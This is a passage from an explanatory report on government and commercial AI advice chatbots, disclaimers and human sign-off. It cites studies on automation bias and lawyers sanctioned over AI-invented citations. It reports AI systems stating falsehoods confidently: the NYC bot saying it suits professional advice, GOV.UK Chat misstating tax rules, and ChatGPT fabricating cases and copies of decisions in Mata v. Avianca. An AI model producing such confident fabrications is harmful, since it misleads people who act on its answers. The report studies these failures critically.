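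The city kept the bot running and strengthened the notice. The page now called it "a beta product", told visitors to double-check answers through the links provided, and added, "Do not use its responses as legal or professional advice". But when The Markup asked the bot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it replied, "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice." A business owner who asked the bot about the notice could have got a clear but wrong answer. The bot's instructions apparently either left out the new notice or didn't get the bot to follow it.

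The city later corrected some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the bot would answer. By early 2026, visitors had to accept the bot's limitations before they could use it, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the bot "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible way to save money. By 4 February 2026, the city had taken it down.

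Nobody has published data on what owners did with the answers, so we don't know whether anyone kept their staff's tips because of the bot, or whether the stronger notice or the compulsory acceptance stopped anyone. Even good usage data would be hard to interpret, because the city changed the notice, the answers and the range of questions over the same period.

The auditors obtained some user feedback from July and August 2025, when people asked the bot more than 2,200 questions. Seventy people gave a thumbs up or thumbs down, and 50 of those ratings were negative. The ratings are a poor guide to harm from wrong answers, partly because so few people responded. Many of the failures the auditors describe are also refusals. For instance, when they asked about business trash disposal, the bot said it had no information, then answered in detail when they asked again. Users notice a refusal immediately,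 but an owner who is wrongly told that she may share in the tips has no reason to complain.

New York City's technology office said the bot was more than 95% accurate. The city's Comptroller recalculated the figure from the number of questions asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025. The bot was probably much better by then than in 2024, but neither figure measures how often it was wrong on questions where acting on a wrong answer would break the law.

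### A warning on a trusted site

The British government took longer to release its chatbot and published more about how people used it. The Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, built a first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023 and later invited 1,000 people to try it. In *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), the service reports that some users "underestimated or dismissed the inaccuracy risks", despite the team's warning, because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

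GOV.UK Chat's designers first put a short warning on the start page, then moved it to a separate "before you start" page. Neither placement worked well enough, according to Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024). Some users believed answers couldn't be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK. Others thought that only a badly worded question could produce an error, or that they would spot any error.

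The team therefore wrote a warning that addressed the beliefs directly. When people first opened the tool, a series of timed chat messages explained that this kind of AI can state false things confidently and that all such tools have this problem. Users then had to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more".

After the redesign, just under 80% of research participants understood that answers could be inaccurate. The Government Digital Service says this was much higher than before, but the post doesn't give the earlier figure, and the researchers had worded the earlier question differently. The comparison also wasn't randomised. It is reasonable to think the new warning helped, but these results don't show by how much. More than a fifth of participants still didn't understand the risk, even though the design made people respond to the warning.

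Users who know that an answer might be wrong still have to check it. For this, the team relied on links under each answer to the GOV.UK pages that the chatbot drew on. The links were labelled "Check this answer" in the late-2024 version that the Government Digital Service (2024) opened to business questions. In the human review entry of its official record of the tool, the UK's technology department, DSIT, identifies the user as the reviewer. The tool encourages users to check the linked pages, but no official approves an answer before they see it.

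### Accuracy went up, satisfaction didn't

Two more pilots followed. The table combines figures from the first pilot, from Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and from the launch announcement, Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

| Test | Scale | What users reported |
|---|---|---|
| Website, 2023 | 1,000 people invited | Nearly 70% found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied (157 responses) |
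| Website, from late 2024 | 10,136 people, 23,838 questions | Answers helped them decide what to do next |
| App, 2025 | 641 people, 2,670 questions | 73% found it useful and 64% were satisfied (45 responses) |
| App, first weeks of release in 2026 | More than 7,800 people, more than 15,000 questions | Not published |

Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% before the release. The underlying models also changed, from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to Anthropic's Claude. Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it would meet all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many of the failed answers dealt with only part of the question.

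Satisfaction, meanwhile, did not change. This is weak evidence, because the surveys were small and reached different people, and satisfaction also depends on speed. Users found the app's average of nearly 11 seconds per answer acceptable, but they were more satisfied when the team simulated faster answers. Still, flat scores are what one would expect if people can't tell accurate answers about tax or benefits from inaccurate ones. A provider relying on satisfaction scores would have missed most of the improvement, and would presumably also miss a decline.

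The published results don't include how often people opened the source links. Users told researchers that they liked having the links, and the designers saw people follow them in early tests. The team also analysed 4,764 user journeys in the web pilot, so it could probably calculate a rate. That rate is the most useful number missing from the project, because most participants in experiments leave such links unopened. For an assistant this accurate, a warning that only made people reject more answers would probably do more harm than good, so much of the warning's value depends on whether people open the links.

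GOV.UK Chat became available in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and launched officially on 14 May. New users now see three screens, one of which reminds them that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check the sources, according to Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). The web version had used a series of messages about the technology and its errors. The designers say condensing these messages didn't make them less clear, but they haven't published a new figure for how many people understand the risk. A guidance page, *About GOV.UK Chat*, repeats the warning under the heading "Double-check your answers".

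In its first weeks, people asked mostly about tax, driving and transport, and benefits. If 90% of the answers were accurate, perhaps a thousand or more of those given before the official launch had something wrong or missing.

### Two tax answers

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a British organisation that helps people on low incomes with tax, tested the GOV.UK chatbot in May 2026 and reported mixed results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The chatbot answered a question about £5,000 of bank interest well, but said that no capital gains tax would arise if someone gave a house to their sister. In fact, UK tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver can owe tax without having received any money.

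Another answer was right in some circumstances. Asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension had to repay a heating payment, the chatbot began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." But people must repay it if their total taxable income is over £35,000, so someone with that pension and £3,000 of other taxable income would have to. The chatbot then suggested checking the threshold and linked to the right page, but the testers worried that people would stop reading after the first line.

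They concluded that accuracy on tax was probably below 90%, but acknowledged that their sample was small. Shortening the chatbot's answers might not help either. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, tested general-purpose models on questions about government services and found that they were less accurate when forced to be concise.

The government says that GOV.UK Chat "does not attempt to provide advice". Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a component that recognises requests for advice and handles them separately. But the answer "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment" tells a particular person what a rule requires of them. To the pensioner, that is compliance advice, whatever the provider calls it. Testers suggested reading the whole answer, opening the links and taking a screenshot, which is more practical than most caveats.

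### What people say on Reddit

When someone asks a public chatbot about their own legal problem, the only record is usually in the provider's logs, but some people write about it afterwards. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) collected 153 such accounts, posted between January 2023 and January 2026 on three Reddit forums about law and three about AI tools. Nine in ten mentioned ChatGPT. The most common subjects were debt and consumer disputes, family matters and housing. In 77% of the accounts, the AI had drafted a letter or other document.

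Only 17.3% of the accounts described independent verification, which the researchers defined as comparing the answer with another AI model, an authoritative legal source or a professional. (The figure seems to be 27 of 156 posts, counted before the researchers removed three duplicates.) Fifteen people had compared several models, and one described making them "argue with each other". If all fifteen are among the 27, that leaves about a dozen who must have checked the law or asked a professional. A second model can catch some errors, but models learn from much of the same text and may share a mistake, such as saying that managers can join the tip pool.

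In 30 accounts (19.6%), people posted the AI's answer on Reddit for comment while they could still change course. The two groups may overlap, so their totals can't be added. In the legal forums, about two-thirds of comments discussed the substance of the problem, and sceptical comments far outnumbered supportive ones. In the AI forums, only 11% of comments were substantive and supportive comments outnumbered sceptical ones, so posters there might be encouraged by people who knew no more about the law than they did.

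Owens and colleagues call 17.3% a lower bound on how many people verify AI legal advice, because someone may phone a lawyer or read the statute without mentioning it in a post. The other 83% therefore didn't necessarily act on the advice without checking it. But the true rate of verification could also be lower than 17.3%, because people sometimes claim checks they didn't make. In the experiment on hedging by Kim and colleagues, participants said they had relied on the linked sources about twice as often as they clicked on one.

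People who post on Reddit also differ from other users. Someone who wants a second opinion has more reason to post than someone who never doubts an answer, which would make posters look more careful than other users. Other biases work in the opposite direction. For example, a person who has asked a lawyer may no longer need Reddit. We can't tell which matters more.

Selection bias is easier to see in the outcomes. Accounts of success outnumbered accounts of harm by at least ten to one, which probably reflects what people like to post more than how well the AI did. Some posts may also be disguised advertising. A good outcome also doesn't show that the advice was right. One landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a formal letter that cited the law, and might have done the same if the letter had got the law wrong. Among the negative accounts, a lawyer found that GPT-4 had invented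 nine of the ten citations in a motion, and another person nearly failed to serve court papers because the AI had made up an address.

The study can't show whether caveats made any difference. Many of these people had presumably seen ChatGPT's standard notice about checking its answers, and most didn't report checking. But some of those who did may have checked because of the notice, and the study has no comparison group of people who hadn't seen it.

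### Being told to see a lawyer

AI answers about the law often end by recommending a professional. All three ChatGPT answers that Schneiders and colleagues print in full do this in some form, suggesting a solicitor, a planning specialist or a housing charity. This makes the participants' ratings harder to interpret, because someone who felt "confident acting on the advice" may have meant that they would follow ChatGPT's account of the law instead of consulting a professional, or that they would see the solicitor it recommended.

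The researchers didn't ask which, and there was no real dispute to observe. Reis and colleagues found referrals in nearly all chatbot replies to patients but didn't follow up with any patients. The published results from MyCity and GOV.UK Chat don't cover whether users went on to consult a professional. So there is no direct evidence here on how often people follow an AI's advice to consult one.

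There is good evidence that many people don't get professional help with legal problems, whoever recommends it. Owens and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States. It found that low-income Americans receive no help, or not enough, with 92% of their civil legal problems. Surveys in several countries show that people seek professional advice for only a minority of such problems, and that they often don't recognise a problem as legal. In England and Wales, a 2012 law removed much of the public funding for housing, benefits and family cases, and some areas now have no legal aid provider.

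Telling people to get a lawyer is circular when they asked the AI because they couldn't get one. One Reddit user facing eviction got a more useful referral. ChatGPT had wrongly counted the user's caregiver grants as income, but in every later session it reminded them to contact a law firm that works for free. A named free service is much easier to act on than "a qualified professional", though we don't know from the account whether the reminders worked.

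The café owner can probably afford a lawyer. Her question is whether it's worth paying for one, and that depends on three things:

value of asking = chance the AI is wrong × cost of acting on the wrong answer × chance the lawyer catches it

Suppose, using invented numbers, that sharing the tips wrongly would cost her $6,000 in repayments and penalties, and that a lawyer charges $400 and would certainly catch the mistake. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time on such questions, asking the lawyer is worth $600 and she should pay. If it is wrong 3% of the time, asking is worth $180 and she shouldn't, at least on financial grounds. The break-even error rate is 400 / 6,000, or about 6.7%. A referral that appears under every answer doesn't show whether the AI's error rate is above or below that, so ignoring it may be sensible. It also gets easier to ignore as the AI improves, even if the cost of a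 mistake stays the same.

A better referral would say when to get help and where. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group recommends considering professional advice when a tax issue is complex, or when someone needs to know whether to do a particular thing. It suggests the charity TaxAid for people on low incomes who meet its criteria. Nobody seems to have tested whether this kind of wording leads more people to seek help.

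Government chatbots could make it even easier to contact a helpline, but they are also partly intended to reduce calls. The British government's helplines receive more than 100,000 calls a day, and one purpose of GOV.UK Chat is to lower that number. Some pilot users said it had saved them a call. This is a benefit when the chatbot's answer is right, but when it is wrong, users who don't call lose the chance that helpline staff would notice the error.

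Other pilot users wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their records. The Government Digital Service says it is working on a way to pass people to a department's support staff within the same chat. That would remove most of the effort of following a referral, and the share of users who accepted the offer would directly measure how many people want a human to check the answer when it takes almost no effort.

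## How a professional reviews an AI draft, and why errors pass

A disclaimer leaves the person who asked the question to check the answer, while required sign-off gives that job to a reviewer. In experiments, qualified people catch many of an AI's mistakes, but they also miss a good share and reject some correct answers. None of the experiments below had a lawyer or tax adviser approving an AI's answer about a rule. The closest involved caseworkers who advise people on public benefits.

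### What the accountant has to check

Suppose one of the café's accountants must approve each reply before the owner sees it. He receives her question, the facts she gave, the draft and the sources it cites. According to the draft, her two shift managers may share in the tip pool because they can't hire or fire anyone. The draft links to the Department of Labor's fact sheet.

| Question for the reviewer | How the draft could be wrong | How he would find out |
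|---|---|---|
| Is the rule real? | It cites a regulation that doesn't exist | Look up the citation |
| Does the source support the claim? | The fact sheet contradicts it | Read the source |
| Is the rule current? | It relies on guidance from before 2018, when Congress barred managers from keeping staff tips | Search for later changes |
| Is it the right jurisdiction? | The federal rule is correct, but the café's state has a stricter one | Look up that state's law |
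| Are the facts right? | One shift manager interviews applicants, and the owner usually takes her advice | Ask the owner |
| Is anything missing? | It doesn't mention that the owner can't take a share either | Research the question himself |

A reviewer can catch an invented regulation or a misread source using only the draft and its links, but has to look beyond them for other errors. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, distinguishes errors of commission, which are present in the text, from errors of omission, where the text lacks something it needs. Nothing in a draft points to an authority it has missed, so the reviewer can find the omission only by redoing the work. Williams cites a New York judge who called the failure to address controlling appellate decisions a major problem in AI-written filings.

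Williams slightly overstates the case in concluding that reviewing the output can't satisfy a duty to catch omissions "even in principle". An accountant with thirty café clients in the state may remember its tip rule and notice that the draft leaves it out. But his memory only helps with questions he has met before, where he needs the assistant least.

Software can take over some of the easy checks. Williams describes a 2026 test in which AI systems looked for errors that researchers had put into legal briefs. The systems reliably found non-existent cases and mismatched names, but not wrong page references or misdescribed rulings. The system that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but it flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones.

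Thorough review can also use up the time the AI saved, a problem Williams calls the "verification-value paradox". The accountant might need an hour to research the question from scratch, but ten minutes to read the draft and open its links. He saves the other fifty minutes only if he doesn't search for what the draft left out.

When a reviewer clicks "approve", the firm's system would typically store the reviewer's name, the time and the version of the draft. This record establishes who is responsible. As Williams argues about lawyers' signatures on court papers, it shows that a review took place, but not that the review was any good. Approval rates don't show this either, since a firm whose reviewers pass 98% of drafts unaltered may have an excellent AI assistant or very lenient reviewers. A log of the reviewer's searches and the sources they opened would be more informative.

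### Checks that come out the same either way

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people supervised an AI agent on programming tasks. Sometimes the agent's work was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it contained a silent defect. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks, never produced evidence that could have exposed the fault, or misread that evidence when they had it.

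The accountant can make the same mistake by clicking the link and confirming that the fact sheet exists. He would find it whether the draft is right or wrong, so finding it shouldn't make him any more confident in the draft, though it probably will. Looking up the state's own tip rule does test the draft, because the result depends on whether the draft is right.

A finished draft also influences which checks occur to him, because of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. If he started from the owner's question, he would ask which laws cover tip pools in her state, but when he starts from the draft, he is more likely to ask whether the fact sheet supports it. Automation bias then makes him more likely to accept that it does. The registry entry for a trial of doctors, copied on MedPath, lists conditions that can worsen this bias, including time pressure, fatigue,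 rewards for speed and a feeling that the responsibility is partly someone else's.

Extra research doesn't necessarily help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people long answers from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, and let them check the claims online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. A group that also had research guidance from the same model did no better overall. The participants weren't experts, and an accountant should know better where to look, but he could still search for "shift manager tip pool allowed", find several pages about federal law that agree with the draft, and stop.

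### When most drafts are right

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in baggage screening and radiology. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51.1% of those cells on average. The miss rate fell as cancerous cells became more common.

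Reviewers sometimes have good reason to let a warning sign pass. Suppose an accountant notices an odd phrase that is three times as common in wrong drafts as in right ones. If half of all drafts are wrong, a draft containing the phrase has a 75% chance of being wrong. If one draft in ten is wrong, the chance is 25%, and if one in fifty is wrong, it is about 6%. In the last case, letting the phrase pass can be reasonable, depending on how much work a check takes and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

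In another invented example, 10 drafts in 100 are wrong and the reviewer catches half of them, so 5 reach clients. After an upgrade, only 2 in 100 are wrong, but he has got used to good drafts and catches only a quarter of the wrong ones, so an average of 1.5 reach clients. Clients are better off, but his review now stops one error in every 200 drafts instead of one in every 20, so a firm that pays him the same for each review gets a tenth of the benefit.

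Judging a cell at a glance is very different from reading a legal answer, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But if the effect carries over at all, laboratory results overstate how well reviewers catch errors in practice. The trials of doctors described next, for example, put errors into half of the cases, far more than a reviewer would expect from a good assistant.

### Forty-four doctors and three planted errors

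*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan. All 44 doctors in the trial had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations, while for the other half the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

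| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers conclude that flawed advice causes automation bias even in doctors with AI training. The planted errors clearly lowered the scores. But because both groups had AI, the trial can't separate the harm done by three pieces of bad advice from the loss of three pieces of good advice. That would have required a third group without AI.

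The figures also show some benefit from review. In the group with planted errors, a doctor who copied ChatGPT throughout would have got only three of the six cases right, or 50%, but the doctors scored 76.1%. In the other group, copying would have given close to 100%, and the doctors scored 90.5%. Their own judgement therefore raised scores by about 26 points when half of the advice was wrong and lowered them by about 10 when all of it was right.

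We can use this to estimate how bad an AI must be before such a review improves accuracy. If the doctors who saw errors did as well as the others on their three clean cases, they must have got about 61.7% of the flawed ones right. With w as the share of recommendations that are wrong:

accuracy with review = 0.905 × (1 − w) + 0.617 × w

accuracy of the AI alone = 1 − w

The two are equal when w is about 13%. Below that, accepting everything would give more correct diagnoses. This rough estimate comes from a small trial and assumes that all the cases were equally hard and that doctors stay just as alert when errors are rare. The second assumption is probably false, which would push the threshold up. The estimate also treats both kinds of mistake as equally harmful.

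### Caseworkers and benefit rules

Caseworkers who help people apply for public benefits have to answer questions about the rules. Nava, which built a chatbot to explain those rules to them, describes a randomised trial in which 125 caseworkers answered hypothetical client questions based on real experience. Those who saw no suggestions answered 49% correctly, and suggestions that were 96% to 100% accurate raised this by 27 percentage points. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that accuracy improved by an average of 40% across the trial, with the largest gains on the most difficult cases.

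Even with a nearly perfect chatbot, the caseworkers answered only about 76% of questions correctly, which means they rejected many correct suggestions. They also accepted wrong ones. On easy questions, where caseworkers did best on their own, an incorrect suggestion cut accuracy by two thirds.

If these caseworkers had signed off the best chatbot's answers and replaced any they disagreed with, clients would have got worse information than from the chatbot alone. A real reviewer who doubts a draft can look up the rule or phone a colleague, so the loss of accuracy in an office should be smaller. But the result fits a 2024 review of 106 experiments, which Recchia and colleagues summarise. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better than either alone when the person was more accurate than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone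 when the AI was more accurate.

That is a problem for sign-off as models improve, because fewer reviewers will be better at law than the assistant. But reviewers can still have facts that the assistant lacks. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier, more hopeful experiment and found that people had probably helped in this way. For example, the accountant who runs the café's payroll may know that one "shift manager" does the hiring. The assistant won't have this fact unless somebody supplies it, however good it is at law.

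Lawyers may also reject good drafts because an AI wrote them. *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024) found that 75 lawyers and law students clearly preferred documents they believed a person had written. The study measured their preferences, not whether they caught errors. Lawyers have also had two years since then to get used to AI.

### Overseers and a biased adviser

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports the largest of these experiments, run by the European Commission's research centre. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to repay. The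 professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

About a third of the professionals chose on their own. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told people which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

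People followed the two AIs equally, even though the generic one came with a specific and true warning. We can't tell whether the warning had some smaller effect, because nobody used the generic AI without it. Without AI advice, people had tended to favour women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair AI, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

These professionals did not follow the AI closely, though. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. Their participants ignored much of the useful information in the grades, but their choices still reflected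 some of the prejudice.

The experiment shows a weakness of reviewing one case at a time, although choosing between applicants isn't the same as approving a draft. Choosing one man over one woman rarely looks like a mistake, and the discrimination appears only when someone adds up many choices. An assistant that resolved every doubtful question about tips in the employer's favour would be just as hard to catch. Each draft might be defensible, and the accountant would have to compare dozens of them to see the pattern.

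In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer and didn't want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

If a finished draft anchors the reviewer, one remedy is to have the reviewer answer before seeing it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other designs with 199 online participants, who had to make meals lower in carbohydrates with help from a fallible AI. Some decided before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Participants rated the most effective designs worst, which may be one reason few products use them.

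A later test with professionals was less encouraging. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Committing to an answer first seems to have made them harder to persuade without making them better at telling good advice from bad.

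A trial with about 100 law students at the University of Minnesota suggests that writing one's own answer first does not give complete protection either. The students wrote a legal memo without AI and then revised it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had 20 minutes for the revision, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that weaker memos often improved and stronger ones sometimes got worse. The law school's explanation is that AI sometimes replaced careful thinking. Some of the pattern could also be chance, because a memo that scored unusually well the first time tends to score lower the second time whatever the student does.

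AI also helped these students on an earlier task. Those who used it to summarise unfamiliar law outperformed the others by 50% to 70%, and they still did better on the next memo, which everyone wrote without AI. So an accountant who lets the assistant explain an area of law won't necessarily reason worse about it afterwards.

Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers, on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before discussing a question with it. This improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but not overall. The accountant could similarly ask the assistant for the best argument that shift managers are not allowed to share the tips. This would help him most on questions where he already suspected a mistake.

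Writing a full answer before reading each draft would take the accountant the hour the assistant was supposed to save. He could instead spend two minutes listing the laws that apply and the facts that matter before he opens the draft. That list would include the state where the café is located and the managers' say in hiring, which this draft is most likely to miss. None of these experiments tested a short list like this.

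### Reasons, ratings and planted errors

Many systems prompt reviewers for a reason only when they disagree with the AI. The Commission researchers' longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), recommends letting people justify their overrides. Those reasons would help a firm find faults in its AI, but if they are compulsory only for rejections, approving becomes quicker. A firm could ask for a reason for approvals too. A useful reason would name a check that could have failed, such as "state labor department page allows it, checked today," rather than "looks correct." None of the studies above measures whether this catches more errors, and a reviewer in a hurry could have an AI write the reason.

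There is better evidence for pointing reviewers towards doubtful drafts. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) repeated the main features of the doctors' trial with 72 doctors trained in AI and ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, plus a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. Their diagnostic reasoning scored 7.6 points higher than the other group's (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

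Unlike a general disclaimer, the traffic light differed from case to case. Its rating was the average from three language models of different families. The experiment can't show whether the light or the general accuracy figure caused the effect, although the light seems more likely. The researchers had planted the errors themselves, so other models had a fair chance of spotting them, but a mistake that the models shared would get a green light.

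A firm can also plant errors to keep reviewers alert. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto scans of real bags. Epping and colleagues tested a version of this on a platform where people compete to label medical images. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed cancerous cells. The platform mixed in test images with known answers, told people whether they had got those right, and ranked them on the results. People missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the images that needed labels when half of the test images showed such cells than when 20% did.

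They also raised more false alarms, so the drop in misses is partly the prevalence effect in reverse. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. If accountants could mark a draft "70% sure", their firm could use those ratings to choose which drafts need more research.

Planted errors would also let the firm measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Williams argues that nobody has this figure for AI drafts of legal work, although every duty to review depends on it. The planted errors would have to include omitted state rules and wrong facts as well as invented citations, or reviewers would get good at finding the errors that software can already find. If a reviewer approved a planted error, the firm would need a reliable way to remove it before a client saw it.

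### What reviewers answer for, and how much they review

Accountability can reduce automation bias, depending on what people are accountable for. In a flight simulation, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An accountant who signs a draft is formally accountable for its accuracy, but if his manager only ever asks how many drafts he cleared that day, he is in practice accountable for speed. This fits the Commission's interviews, in which professionals put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

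Even a conscientious reviewer can have too much work to check it all carefully. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline marks or on the kinds of answer the AI was likely to misjudge. The workshops didn't measure whether this approach caught more errors.

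Limiting the number of drafts per hour would give the accountant time to look for omissions, but it would also raise the price of each review. It would be cheaper to vary the time he spends on each draft. He could approve a draft about a filing deadline after checking the date, but research a draft about managers' tips properly, because the answer depends on state law and on facts the owner may have left out. The American Bar Association's opinion allows lawyers to do this, but they need to know which kinds of question the assistant gets wrong. Williams complains that courts and bar associations tell them to find that out for themselves.

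The Minnesota researchers recommend that lawyers avoid using AI under artificially tight deadlines or when mentally tired. This is sensible advice, though a ready-made draft is probably most tempting at those times.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, thinks requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require. The policies then lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms, because an agency can point to its human overseer instead of fixing the faults. *Streamlining Software Reviews* (2024), which takes up his argument, gives the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its manual says the algorithm can make mistakes and encourages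 staff to override it using professional judgement.

Green argues that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the kind of oversight it plans. Green would also let the public review that justification. In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly argues for human overseers only where they have proved effective at preventing harm in the case at hand.

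One reply is that oversight sometimes works, so the task is to find out when. An article in The Parliament Magazine calls for mandatory tests of human oversight and mentions child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) accepts that the evidence is mixed and tries to set out the conditions for success. As Faas and colleagues summarise them, an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over his own conduct and the right intentions. The accountant meets these conditions if he can block the reply, knows or can look up the state's law, isn't exhausted, and cares more about finding mistakes than clearing the queue.

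Others reply that a single reviewer was never meant to be the only safeguard. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, share Green's worry and warn of an "illusion of human control" when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They propose several layers of oversight, in which one person corrects individual outputs, developers look for patterns across many outputs and fix the system, and compliance staff enforce the rules. Developers could notice that an assistant always sides with employers, which the accountant would miss. This doesn't fully answer Green, however, because a firm can also point to three ineffective layers as evidence of oversight.

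Green wrote about governments that make decisions about people, and his objection is weaker for a café owner asking for advice. She can ignore the reply, and without the accountant she might act on the same draft unchecked. Even an accountant who catches only half of the errors is an improvement, as long as he doesn't reject too many correct answers and she doesn't stop checking the draft herself because he approved it.

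The objection is stronger against a provider that uses sign-off to justify releasing an assistant it knows is unreliable on tip law. The accountant's approval would move the blame to him even if he had no realistic chance of finding the error. Anthropic's policy at least requires a qualified reviewer, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI asks a firm to show that its reviewers catch mistakes.

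## What happens to sign-off in everyday work

Court rulings, internal company records and usage data give some idea of how lawyers, insurance doctors and software developers approve machine-generated work under ordinary pressure. Reviewers in experiments, by contrast, have a handful of cases and know that researchers are watching. Some of the professionals signed without reading anything. Others approve nearly everything they see, which may be fine if nearly all of it is right. Little of this evidence concerns compliance advice, though the lawyers were at least responsible for statements of law.

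### What a lawyer's signature promises

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. Some courts now state this duty explicitly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

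The best-known breach is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023. A passenger had sued the airline Avianca over an injury, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim. One of the passenger's lawyers, whose firm's research subscription gave him limited access to federal cases, used ChatGPT to find precedents. A colleague signed the filing. According to the court's opinion, he had read it for style but hadn't looked up any of the cases.

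At least six of the cases did not exist, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of decisions involving such errors. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. Judge Kevin Castel found bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

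The signature established who was responsible, but it hadn't led the signer to look anything up. Later penalties have mostly been modest as well. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204 among the 158 US entries in the database that involve a lawyer and a sum of money.

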